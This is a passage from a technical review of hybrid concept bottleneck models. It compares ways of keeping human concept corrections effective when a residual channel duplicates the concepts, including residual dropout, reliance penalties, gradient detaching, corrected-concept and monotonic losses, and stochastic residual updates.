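The residual adds 35 points on incomplete FashionMNIST, which brings the model level with an ordinary network at 92.7%. It adds less than two points on the other tasks. On CelebA it could add little, since an ordinary network reaches only 78.5%. Kalampalikis and colleagues inspected the residual in one CelebA model and found that it had become a constant.

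The results on incomplete FashionMNIST are close to those of an ideal residual, which would only distinguish the three tops from each other and the three shoes from each other. With such a residual, accuracy with concepts from a random image would be about 22%, the chance that both images belong to the same group. Accuracy with a random residual would be about 60%, because the model would still correctly classify the four classes that the concepts identify and would guess among three classes for the other six. The measured accuracies are 33% with random concepts and 57% with a random residual. The residual's outputs also vary a lot for classes such as "T-shirt" and "ankle boot" and hardly at all for "trouser", which fits the earlier finding that the residual mainly supports classes the concepts can't identify.

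On cleaned CUB, accuracy with random concepts falls to about 1%, compared with 19% under the best penalty in the comparison by Zabounidis and colleagues. The two experiments used different networks and training procedures, so they don't prove that dropout is better than CLUB. Still, 1% is the strongest result on this test for any hybrid with a complete concept set discussed here.

Part of this effect may come from extra label information in the concept scores. CREAM trains concepts and labels jointly and uses unrounded concept scores, so when the residual is missing most of the time, the model can reduce the label loss by encoding such information in the scores. Random concepts would then destroy accuracy even though the label depended on more than the concepts. The restricted links between concepts and classes prevented this leakage on incomplete FashionMNIST, where the model without a residual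 stayed below the 60% limit. On CUB, every concept is linked to every class, so the links can't prevent it.

CREAM's accuracy on CUB and CelebA dropped when Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected many concepts, though the drop was smaller with a residual. This fits the suspicion that the concept scores carry extra information, which corrections would erase. Anyone who uses residual dropout should therefore also prevent the label loss from changing the concept predictor, or train the label predictor on true or rounded concepts.

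The evidence that dropout itself makes a difference comes from varying p within CREAM. With p close to zero, CCI fell below 0.5. Shuffling the concepts did more damage than shuffling the residual once p exceeded about 0.75 on incomplete FashionMNIST and about 0.3 on the complete version. On complete FashionMNIST, models with higher p, and therefore higher CCI, also gained more accuracy from corrections. Kalampalikis and colleagues plot correction curves by CCI only for this dataset, where models predict about 98% of concepts correctly, leaving few mistakes to correct.

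They also removed groups of concepts from CUB. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% of the concepts were gone, but predictions relied increasingly on the residual. With p = 0.1, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were missing, whereas with p = 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 even with about 90% missing.

### Why accuracy survives when p is close to 1

Kalampalikis and colleagues were surprised that CREAM matched an ordinary network on incomplete tasks even with p near 1 (they tried values up to 0.99). On complete tasks, accuracy declined slightly as p rose.

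The training objective explains most of this. The parameters that produce the residual appear only in the loss term that includes the residual. Multiplying that term by 1 − p shrinks its gradient without moving its minimum, so with enough training, a residual that is present 1% of the time can learn the same thing as one that is always present. It would learn nothing only at p = 1, where accuracy on incomplete FashionMNIST would fall to about 57%.

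The remaining 1% also gave the residual a fair amount of training. Each model trained on 50,000 images in each of 50 epochs, so the residual was present for about 25,000 image presentations. Its task was easy, since it only had to tell apart three kinds of top and three kinds of shoe, using features from a network already fine-tuned on the dataset. The optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps for the recent size of the gradient, which can offset part of the slowdown from dropout. A harder task might need more epochs. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest that dropout slows the residual's learning and that extra epochs may help when accuracy depends mainly on the residual.

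Residual dropout changes the label predictor more than the residual. It forces the label predictor to work well with the concepts alone, but it doesn't directly penalize the residual for copying them, so a probe might still recover the concepts from CREAM's residual.

### Shrinking the residual when concepts are uncertain

Dropout does not depend on the input, so the trained model uses the residual at full strength even on images where the residual is unreliable. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest making the use of the residual depend on how uncertain the concept predictions are. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues had already built such a model, MixCEM, in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025).

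They were responding to a failure on inputs unlike the training data, such as bird photographs with added noise. In models with a residual or similar bypass, accuracy on noisy photographs stayed well below accuracy on clean ones even after they corrected every concept, because the noise still distorted the residual. In a plain bottleneck, the two accuracies converged. They argue that, for any input, accuracy after a correction should at least match that of the best possible classifier given only the corrected concepts.

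MixCEM represents each concept by learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", that are the same for all images. To each it adds a residual vector r(x) computed from the image, scaled by the certainty of the concept prediction:

shared vector + (1 − H(p̂)) · r(x).

Here p̂ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p̂) is its entropy in bits. After training, a calibration step adjusts the probabilities to better reflect how often the model is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both normal and shifted inputs, with and without corrections.

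The scaling helps against duplication mainly where help is least needed. If p̂ is 0.5, the residual disappears and cannot counteract a correction. If the concept is present but the model gives it a probability of only 0.05, the residual keeps 71% of its strength. As explained earlier, a copy is most likely to cancel a correction when the model makes this kind of confident mistake.

### Penalizing reliance on the residual

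Debot and Marra penalize the influence of the residual directly. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) counts how often the predicted label stays the same when a fixed value r₀ replaces the input's own residual. Counting is not differentiable, so the penalty compares probabilities instead. Written as a loss to minimize, the objective is

label loss + α · concept loss + β · D( p(y | c, r), p(y | c, r₀) ),

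where D is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as total variation distance or a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The label loss uses the input's own residual. Training learns r₀ together with the rest of the model, which is cheaper than averaging over all the residuals in the training data. In the example with one concept and a perfect copy, the difference is zero only if w_r = 0, so a strong penalty leads to the split (4, 0), which responds fully to corrections.

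Their experiments covered five model designs, with penalty weights from 0 to 5 and three random seeds. The label predictor received predicted concepts rounded to 0 or 1, and the label loss could not change the concept predictor. This rules out the alternative explanation that complicates CREAM's results on CUB.

On CelebA, the labels were whether a person is male, young or attractive, and the concepts were the other annotated attributes, which don't fully determine the labels. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, and the penalty raised it but somewhat reduced accuracy. The reduction could be very small with a linear label predictor, where the most accurate penalized model scored 84.75% and the most accurate unpenalized one 84.94%. The penalty also shifted many of the largest weights for "young" from residual dimensions to attributes such as grey hair.

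The other task was the digit addition mentioned earlier, which has a complete concept set. Models with a neural label predictor still used the residual when trained only for accuracy. With the penalty, they stopped using it and remained highly accurate. Models with linear label predictors could not stop using the residual and remain highly accurate. Concept Memory Reasoner, which applies learned logic rules, also failed at first, although its rules can in principle express addition. Debot and Marra gave it rules extracted from a decision tree, and it then reached nearly perfect accuracy with almost no reliance on the residual.

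The penalty also made models gain more accuracy from concept corrections. Debot and Marra tested this by taking the most accurate unpenalized configuration of each design, retraining it with different penalty weights, and correcting concepts in a random order. They show the results as curves and don't report how much of the residual's content duplicated the concepts.

### When the residual contains only useful information

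The difference between lower reliance and less duplication matters most when the concepts lack a lot of information. Suppose four bird species are equally common. Black wings (the concept C) separate them into two pairs, and a long bill (the missing factor U) distinguishes the species within each pair, so C and U are independent. If the residual stores only U, it duplicates nothing, and a penalty on its mutual information with C would be zero. Correcting the wing concept then always leads to the right species.

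The penalty on reliance is not. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the right species, with the rest going to the other member of the pair. With the replacement r₀, the model can't tell the two apart. If D is total variation distance, the average difference between the predictions is at least q − ½, so the best the model can do is to minimize

−ln q + β · (q − ½).

If β is at most 1, the best q is 1 and the model uses the bill fully. Between 1 and 2, the best q is 1/β, so with β = 1.5 the model gives the right species a probability of only 67%. When β is 2 or more, the best q is ½ and the model doesn't use the bill at all. Accuracy stays at 100% while β is below 2, because the right species is still the most probable, and falls to 50% when β reaches 2. On real data accuracy would decline more gradually, but a builder who increases β while watching only accuracy could still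 miss that the probabilities get worse first.

Residual dropout treats the same model differently. Its objective is

−(1 − p) · ln q + p · ln 2,

which is lowest at q = 1 for every p below 1. Dropout requires good predictions from the concepts alone but does not penalize the residual for improving on them. That is why it suits very incomplete concept sets such as CIFAR-100's superclasses, where a strong penalty on reliance would push accuracy towards the plain bottleneck's 11%. The penalty makes sense for a builder who, like Debot and Marra, objects to any unexplained influence on the label, whether or not it duplicates a concept. CelebA doesn't show what the penalty costs when most of the label information is missing, because its attributes already predict the labels fairly well.

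### Gradient detaching and a direct comparison

A third way to protect the concepts' influence is to train their part of the label predictor separately. In the model of Shang and colleagues, the label scores are the sum of a linear classifier on the concepts and a linear classifier on the residual. Each batch goes through the model twice:

1. The concept classifier predicts the label alone, and the label loss updates only this classifier.
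2. The model adds the residual's scores. The label loss now updates the residual and its classifier, while the concept classifier stays fixed.

Gradient detaching is named for its second pass, in which no gradient reaches the concept classifier. Because that classifier is trained without the residual, the residual can't take weight away from the concepts.

But the residual can still add a score that counteracts a correction. Suppose the concept classifier computes 4c − 2 and the residual adds w·(r − ½), where r copies the predicted concept. If the model misses a concept that is present and a person corrects it, the concept part rises from −2 to +2, while the residual part stays at −w/2. The predicted label becomes correct only if w is below 4. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct scores get larger, so minimizing it in the second pass favors a larger w even when the concepts already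 determine the label. Shang and colleagues limit this with a regularization term on the residual's classifier.

They also use the residual only temporarily. After training it, they replace its dimensions one at a time with named concepts from a large list, choosing directions close to the descriptions of existing words. On CUB this raised accuracy from 59.9% with the initial concepts to 62.4%. Once every dimension has a name, no residual is left to duplicate the concepts, although each name is only as accurate as the match between the word and the learned direction. Their main experiments measure accuracy and the number of concepts needed, not how well the model responds to corrections.

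Debot and Marra compared the three methods on CelebA, using a hybrid with a neural label predictor. Detaching raised SIS only slightly. Dropout raised it more, but only as far as was possible without lowering accuracy, as expected from the four-species example. The reliance penalty gave the highest SIS.

Debot and Marra's comparison favours their own method, because their penalty optimizes almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. They also apparently computed SIS for the dropout models by replacing the residual with its average. Replacing it with zeros would have been fairer, since the dropout models had learned to work with a residual of zeros.

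Their version of detaching also differs from the original. According to the description, it adds the outputs of two sigmoid functions, each between 0 and 1. If the code does the same, the residual can only raise the probability of "yes", and the sum can exceed 1. In the original, the residual adds to the scores before they become probabilities, so it can raise or lower them.

The comparison plots accuracy against SIS and includes no correction curves for dropout or detaching. A model can have a low SIS and still respond well to corrections, as in the four-species example, where the residual decides between two species and every correction of the wings works. To learn which method best keeps corrections effective, a builder would have to train a model with each of the three methods on an incomplete concept set and compare the models' accuracy with true and with random concepts.

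## Training the label predictor on corrected concepts

Another approach trains the label predictor on the inputs it will receive after a correction, with true values in the concept slots and the residual unchanged. The residual may still contain copies of the concepts, but they do no damage if the predictor learns to follow the concept slots whenever the two disagree.

### The corrected-concept loss

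Espinosa Zarlenga defines the corrected-concept loss as

L_int = average of ℓ( f(c, r(x)), y ),

where c contains the true concepts, r(x) is the residual computed from the image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. Training adds this term, with a weight λ_int, to the concept loss and the ordinary label loss, which uses predicted concepts. Each step needs one more pass through the label predictor but none through the image network. In one model this made training about 10% longer. If the concept slots hold unbounded scores, training inserts +5 for "present" and −5 for "absent".

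In the earlier example, the score is w_c·c + w_r·r − 2 and r is a copy of the predicted concept. If the concept is present but the model misses it, r = 0 and the ordinary loss is the same for every split of the weights. The corrected-concept loss sets c to 1, so the score becomes w_c − 2 and the loss is 0.13 for the split (w_c, w_r) = (4, 0), 0.69 for (2, 2) and 2.13 for (0, 4). On images where the copy is right, all splits still have the same loss, so the incentive to put weight on c comes only from training images where the copy is wrong.

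As λ_int grows, the other label loss becomes negligible and the method approaches independent training, where the label predictor learns only from true concepts.

An older method, RandInt, corrects concepts at random during training. Each step replaces each predicted concept with its true value with probability p_int, usually 0.25, and computes the label loss on the mixture of predicted and true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced RandInt in 2022 for concept embedding models, which compute two vectors per concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept in these models selects the vector that matches its true value.

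Espinosa Zarlenga describes RandInt as an implicit way to minimize the corrected-concept loss, but RandInt is closer to an ordinary label loss on partly corrected inputs. With 22 concepts and p_int = 0.25, RandInt corrects 5.5 concepts per step on average and practically never all 22, whereas the corrected-concept loss uses inputs with all 22 corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga also reports that the corrected-concept loss made large hybrids responsive to corrections without loss of accuracy, which RandInt had not done in 2022.

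### Sufficiency and localization

Espinosa Zarlenga uses the corrected-concept loss to argue that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because models with incomplete concept sets need some of it. Such leakage is benign, in this account, if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid with predicted concepts ĉ, they are

- sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)
- localization: I(y; ĉ_i | r, ĉ_−i) ≈ I(y; c_i | c_−i) for every concept i,

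where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the residual to supply all the label information that the concepts lack. Localization requires a predicted concept to add as much label information to the rest of the model's representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Minimizing the corrected-concept loss maximizes sufficiency. For a fixed residual, the loss of the best label predictor is the entropy H(y | c, r), which equals H(y | c) − I(y; r | c). The first term depends only on the data, so the loss can fall only if I(y; r | c) rises. This proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to be optimal, and it applies to the loss over the whole population of images rather than over a training set.

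Sufficiency allows duplication, because a residual that holds the missing factor and a copy of every concept is as sufficient as one that holds only the missing factor. Localization limits duplication because if the residual contains an exact copy of ĉ_i, then ĉ_i adds nothing to it and the left-hand side is zero. However, the right-hand side is also near zero when the other concepts already imply c_i, as they often do on cleaned CUB, so a model can copy the concept and still satisfy localization.

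Localization can also rule out a harmless residual. In the example where wings and tails match in 90% of birds, the harmless residual, which stores the tail colour, violates localization by 0.53 bits. The XOR encoding violates it by only 0.47 bits, even though it makes corrections harmful. The corrected-concept loss ranks the two correctly because it penalizes the wrong labels that the XOR encoding causes after corrections.

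No term in the training objective enforces localization, because the mutual information involved is too hard to estimate. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to emerge anyway from simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. If the true concepts are already in their slots, the residual only has to learn what is missing, which should be easier than learning the concepts too.

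This argument is plausible when the missing factor is a separate feature, such as bill length. It is weaker for bird species in general, because a network that learns to recognize the species thereby learns both the missing information and all the class-level attributes. Recognizing only the missing part may not be simpler.

### The test with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the loss on CUB with 22 concepts from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. The hybrid had 500 residual dimensions and a linear label predictor. The loss weight, λ_int = 5, gave the best correction curve on validation data.

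Before any correction, the hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy and an independently trained bottleneck without a residual reached 47.6%, although both models predicted concepts about equally well. The hybrid's accuracy rose steeply with corrections and ended higher than the bottleneck's with all 22 concepts corrected. When the same hybrid was trained without the corrected-concept loss, corrections hardly changed its accuracy.

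The residual in this model probably duplicates concepts. Marcou and colleagues, who reduced CUB to 22 concepts in the same way, found that a linear classifier on the true concepts reaches 84.9% accuracy. The missing concepts explain only about 15 points of the bottleneck's errors, and most of the rest come from mispredicted concepts. A residual limited to the missing information could fix few of those errors, so much of the hybrid's 26-point lead probably comes from features that the 22 concepts already cover. If so, corrections work despite the duplication, which supports training the label predictor on corrected concepts. Nobody has reported a probe of this residual that would settle whether it duplicates concepts.

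In a second experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary image classifier, picked 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and trained it with the corrected-concept loss but no concept loss. The model still responded when true concept values replaced these neurons' outputs. The neurons had also learned to predict the concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 81%. This is probably because the label predictor learns to use true concept values at those positions, and the ordinary label loss then trains the image network to produce similar values there.

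The hybrids also became responsive on four other tasks:

- CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts
- Animals with Attributes 2 with nine concepts
- CUB with all 312 attributes
- SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes

Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid uses concepts the same way as the bottleneck by comparing the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two bottlenecks trained from different random seeds. The overlap was 2.01 for a hybrid trained without the corrected-concept loss.

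This is good evidence that the loss moves weight to the concept slots, but the loss doesn't limit the residual's influence, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Residual values also have no fixed scale, so their weights can't be compared with the concepts' weights. The random-concept test would measure the residual's influence, but Espinosa Zarlenga did not run it.

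Testing a model with wrong concepts as well as correct ones gives a fuller measure of how much it relies on them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares a model called LDCBM with a concept embedding model on CUB. LDCBM gained more from true concepts and lost more from deliberately wrong ones, as one would expect if it bypasses its concepts less.

### Why the two conditions do not prevent harm

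Verghese and colleagues replied in October 2026 by proving that correcting a concept can raise the label's squared error by any amount, even in a model that meets localization exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency.

Their proof uses the XOR construction described earlier, with independent fair coins C (the concept) and U (the missing factor), the label C + bU and the residual Z = Ĉ XOR U. The predicted concept Ĉ is wrong with probability p, and the label predictor computes

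f(c, z) = c + b·(c XOR z).

When C = 1 and U = 0, the right label is 1. If the model wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, then Z = 0 and the predicted label is 0, which is off by 1. Correcting the concept changes the prediction to 1 + b·(1 XOR 0) = 1 + b, which is off by b.

The conditions hold for the following reasons:

- Localization: the label reveals both C and U, because its four possible values are all different. The true concept therefore shares one bit with the label. The predicted concept also adds one bit once Z is known, because Z alone reveals nothing about Ĉ, while Z and the label together determine it. The two sides are equal.
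- Sufficiency: given C, the label is missing one bit, the value of U. Z and C together reveal U except when the concept prediction was wrong, so the shortfall is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. At p = 0.01 it is 0.08 bits.

The harm can be arbitrarily large because one can first choose p small enough for the required sufficiency and then choose b as large as desired.

This construction has limited implications for a classifier. The harm is large partly because b stretches the label's scale. As a share of the label's variance, the error after correction always stays below 4p, which is 4% at p = 0.01. The correction also makes the model's errors larger without changing which cases it gets wrong, so the share of exactly right labels stays the same.

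The label predictor in the proof is also the best one for predicted concepts. Training with the corrected-concept loss would change this model, because storing U itself in the residual would reduce that loss to zero. The theorem shows that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections, but it does not show that the loss fails when all concepts are corrected.

### Partial corrections and the monotonic loss

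People rarely correct every concept, and the corrected-concept loss covers only the case where they do. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a loss for the steps in between. Let S be a set of concepts already corrected, i one more concept, and ℓ(S) an image's label loss after the corrections in S. The monotonic loss is

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S with i added) − ℓ(S)).

The penalty is zero if no further correction increases the label loss. There are too many possible correction steps to check them all, so training samples five per batch. To sample a step, it draws the number of already corrected concepts from a uniform distribution, then picks those concepts and the next one to correct at random. The penalty's gradient reaches the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because training could otherwise distort them to lower the penalty.

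On synthetic data with five known concepts, 84% of correction sequences passed through a harmful state when training used neither loss. The corrected-concept loss removed the average harm after all five corrections but not the harm along the way. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm along the way by up to 99.7%.

The test on CUB used the 80 sets of 50 concepts mentioned earlier, with 32 residual dimensions and 512 random correction orders per model. An order counts as harmful if the average test loss rises above its starting value at any intermediate point. With the corrected-concept loss alone, 91.2% of orders were harmful. Adding the monotonic loss with a weight of 100 reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction was 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with the corrected-concept loss alone and 78.1% with both.

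These percentages count a sequence as harmful if the loss rises by as little as 10⁻⁸ nats, and most of the increases were small. The largest increase in a sequence averaged 0.0054 nats with the corrected-concept loss alone and 0.0004 with both, while the uncorrected loss of such models is around 0.74 nats. Correcting all 50 concepts also brought little benefit, improving the label loss by 0.0019 nats with the corrected-concept loss.

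These hybrids therefore hardly responded to corrections in either direction, unlike Espinosa Zarlenga's. The annotations probably explain much of the difference, because Verghese and colleagues used CUB's noisy raw attributes instead of the cleaned ones.

A weak response is also the easiest way to lower the monotonic loss. A label predictor that ignores the concept slots, like the split (0, 4), has a monotonic loss of zero. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by rebuilding the CUB experiment with 80 new concept sets. They got nearly the same reduction in harmful sequences, 39.5 percentage points. But in all 80 sets, the label loss was higher with the monotonic term, by about 0.005 nats before, during and after correction. Part of the apparent improvement came from this higher starting loss, because harm is measured from each model's own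 uncorrected loss.

To isolate the response to corrections, Lai and colleagues froze everything except the weights from concepts to labels. With the monotonic loss, single corrections caused 8.5% as much harm as without it, but brought only 9.3% of the benefit. They also tried a much cruder method on the full models, taking the hybrids trained without the monotonic loss and multiplying the effect of every correction by a constant, typically 0.13. This matched the monotonic loss on the largest harm along the way and gave a lower label loss at every stage.

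One suggested reason for the lost benefit is that the penalty applies to each image separately, so it also penalizes corrections that help on average. Suppose a correction lowers the loss by 0.3 on 80% of images and raises it by 0.2 on the rest. The average loss falls by 0.2, but the penalty is 0.04, or 4 when multiplied by its weight of 100. In the trained models, 83% of the remaining penalty on training images came from steps that reduced the average loss.

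At the smaller weights of 1 and 3, the monotonic loss achieved 10% and 28% of the full reduction in harm without raising the label loss on partly corrected inputs. Lai and colleagues also tried the ordinary label loss on partly corrected inputs, which is much like RandInt. It did not reduce harm, but it lowered the label loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007 nats. This is the better result for a builder who wants labels to be right after corrections.

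The same trade-off appeared in models for breast ultrasound, where the concepts are a radiologist's descriptions of a lesion. Lai and colleagues compared training on the average loss over possible corrections with training on the worst loss. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced both harm and benefit in all 21 comparisons, and benefit always fell by more than harm. These were concept embedding models with weak concept predictions, so the size of the effect may differ in hybrids.

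### Updating the residual after a correction

In the methods described so far, the residual keeps its old value when a person corrects a concept. Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models, by Marcou and colleagues, also update the residual. For each image, the model predicts a joint normal distribution over one score per concept and one per residual unit, with means μ_c and μ_r and a covariance matrix with blocks Σ_cc, Σ_cr, Σ_rc and Σ_rr. It samples scores from this distribution, converts them to probabilities with a sigmoid, and draws a 0 or 1 from each probability.

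When a person corrects the concepts, the model sets their scores to z_c, which it takes from the same percentiles that Koh and colleagues used. The residual scores then follow the conditional distribution, with

mean μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c) and covariance Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr.

Suppose one concept and one residual unit each have a variance of 1. The concept's mean score is −1 (a probability of 27%), and the residual's is −0.5 (38%). When a person marks the concept as present, its score moves to the 95th percentile, which in this example is 2.94 (95%). This raises the concept score by 3.94 and shifts the residual's mean by 3.94 times the covariance between the two.

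| Covariance | Residual mean after correction | Residual variance | Probability at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 2.66 | 0.36 | 93% |

With a covariance of 0.8, a copy of the concept in the residual changes along with the concept, so it no longer counteracts the correction. The update can also add useful information. If the tail colour is uncertain, setting the wing colour to black should make a black tail more likely. With a covariance of zero, nothing changes. The update accounts only for linear dependence between the scores, so it would not repair the XOR encoding in the theorem, where the residual is independent of the concept.

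Learning a useful covariance is the difficult part. The residual has no annotations, so the model can learn how the residual units should vary with the concepts only from the label losses. Another term in the objective pushes the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix towards zero to prevent overfitting, which also discourages links between concepts and residual. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with the number of units, reaching about 136,000 distinct entries per image for 22 concepts and 500 residual units.

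Marcou and colleagues add a corrected-concept loss in which the label predictor receives the true concepts and the updated residual. On CUB with 22 concepts and 20 residual units, this raised accuracy before correction from 64.4% to 68.2%. With all concepts corrected, accuracy passed 90%, above the 84.9% achievable from the true concepts alone. The model also beat concept embedding models when people corrected only a few concepts. On Animals with Attributes 2 with nine concepts, the loss made almost no difference before correction (91.8% against 91.9%) and a small difference afterwards.

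The loss mattered most for the model with 500 residual units, which had barely responded without it. With the loss, accuracy rose steeply for both 20 and 500 units, along similar curves.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to updating the residual, because Marcou and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical version with a fixed residual. The advantage with few corrections could come from updating the concepts that correlate with the corrected ones. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, with a fixed residual and the corrected-concept loss, also responded well to corrections with 500 dimensions. An ablation would show whether the covariance matrix is worth including.

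### Why true concepts were not enough in 2023

The 2023 benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They gave the label predictor true concepts throughout training, so their only label loss was the corrected-concept loss. Their unpenalized hybrids lost very little accuracy on cleaned CUB and CIFAR-100 when given random concepts, although by Espinosa Zarlenga's argument this training should have taught them to rely on the concepts.

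The likely explanation is that the network fits its training images almost perfectly. The copied-concept example shows how much this matters. Suppose the label predictor trains only on true concepts, half of the images have the concept, and the residual holds one or 20 copies that are wrong on some share of the training images. Weight decay is again set so that the weights add up to 4. The table gives the score after someone corrects a missed concept. The label is right only if this score is positive.

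| Training images with a wrong copy | Score, 1 copy | Score, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.8 |
| 1% | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| 5% | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| 10% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| 20% | +1.1 | +0.2 |

With 20 copies, corrections start to work only when the copies are wrong on about 18% of training images. A network that has memorized its training set makes few errors on those images, so it is near the top of the table even if it often errs on new ones.

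Espinosa Zarlenga had the same problem on SUN, which has only about 20 images per class, and randomly dropped 75% of the residual units during training to stop the residual from memorizing the images. This was in addition to using the corrected-concept loss. Memorization was less of a risk for Verghese and colleagues, because they kept the image network frozen and trained only linear layers on top of it.

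But Espinosa Zarlenga's CUB hybrid also fine-tuned its image network, on about 4,800 photographs, so memorization can't be the only difference. Several others could matter:

- Espinosa Zarlenga kept the label loss on predicted concepts and let it change the concept predictor. Zabounidis and colleagues used neither.
- Espinosa Zarlenga chose λ_int by the correction curve on validation images, which favours responsive models. The 2023 benchmark had no such step.
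- The 22-concept set leaves the residual with something useful to add, while the cleaned CUB set of 2023 was complete.

The two studies also tested different things. Espinosa Zarlenga reports the effect of correcting the concepts, and the unpenalized hybrids of 2023 responded to correction too, gaining 14 points on cleaned CUB. Those hybrids failed when the concepts were made random. None of the 2026 experiments with the corrected-concept loss includes that test, so Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid might also fail it.

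The baselines also differ. The 2026 baselines were hybrids that had trained only on predicted concepts and ignored corrections, whereas in 2023 even the unpenalized hybrids had trained on true concepts. The corrected-concept loss may therefore bring a hybrid roughly to the level of the 2023 baselines. If so, CLUB's 11-point gain on CIFAR-100 with true superclasses came on top of the gain from training on true concepts.

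The missing experiment would train four versions of one hybrid on the same incomplete concept set, using the corrected-concept loss, a mutual-information penalty, both or neither. All four would keep the label loss on predicted concepts. Each version would then be tested with true concepts, random concepts and random residuals, and with increasing numbers of concepts corrected. CIFAR-100 would suit this experiment well because the scores of an ideal hybrid are known.

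A builder can check for memorization with much less work by freezing the trained network and refitting only the label predictor, using true concepts and images the network has not seen. The residual makes its usual number of mistakes on those images, so the label loss depends on whether the predictor uses the concepts or the residual's copies of them. If replacing the concepts with random ones lowers the refitted model's accuracy much more than it lowered the original's, the original label predictor relied on a residual that was reliable only on its training images.
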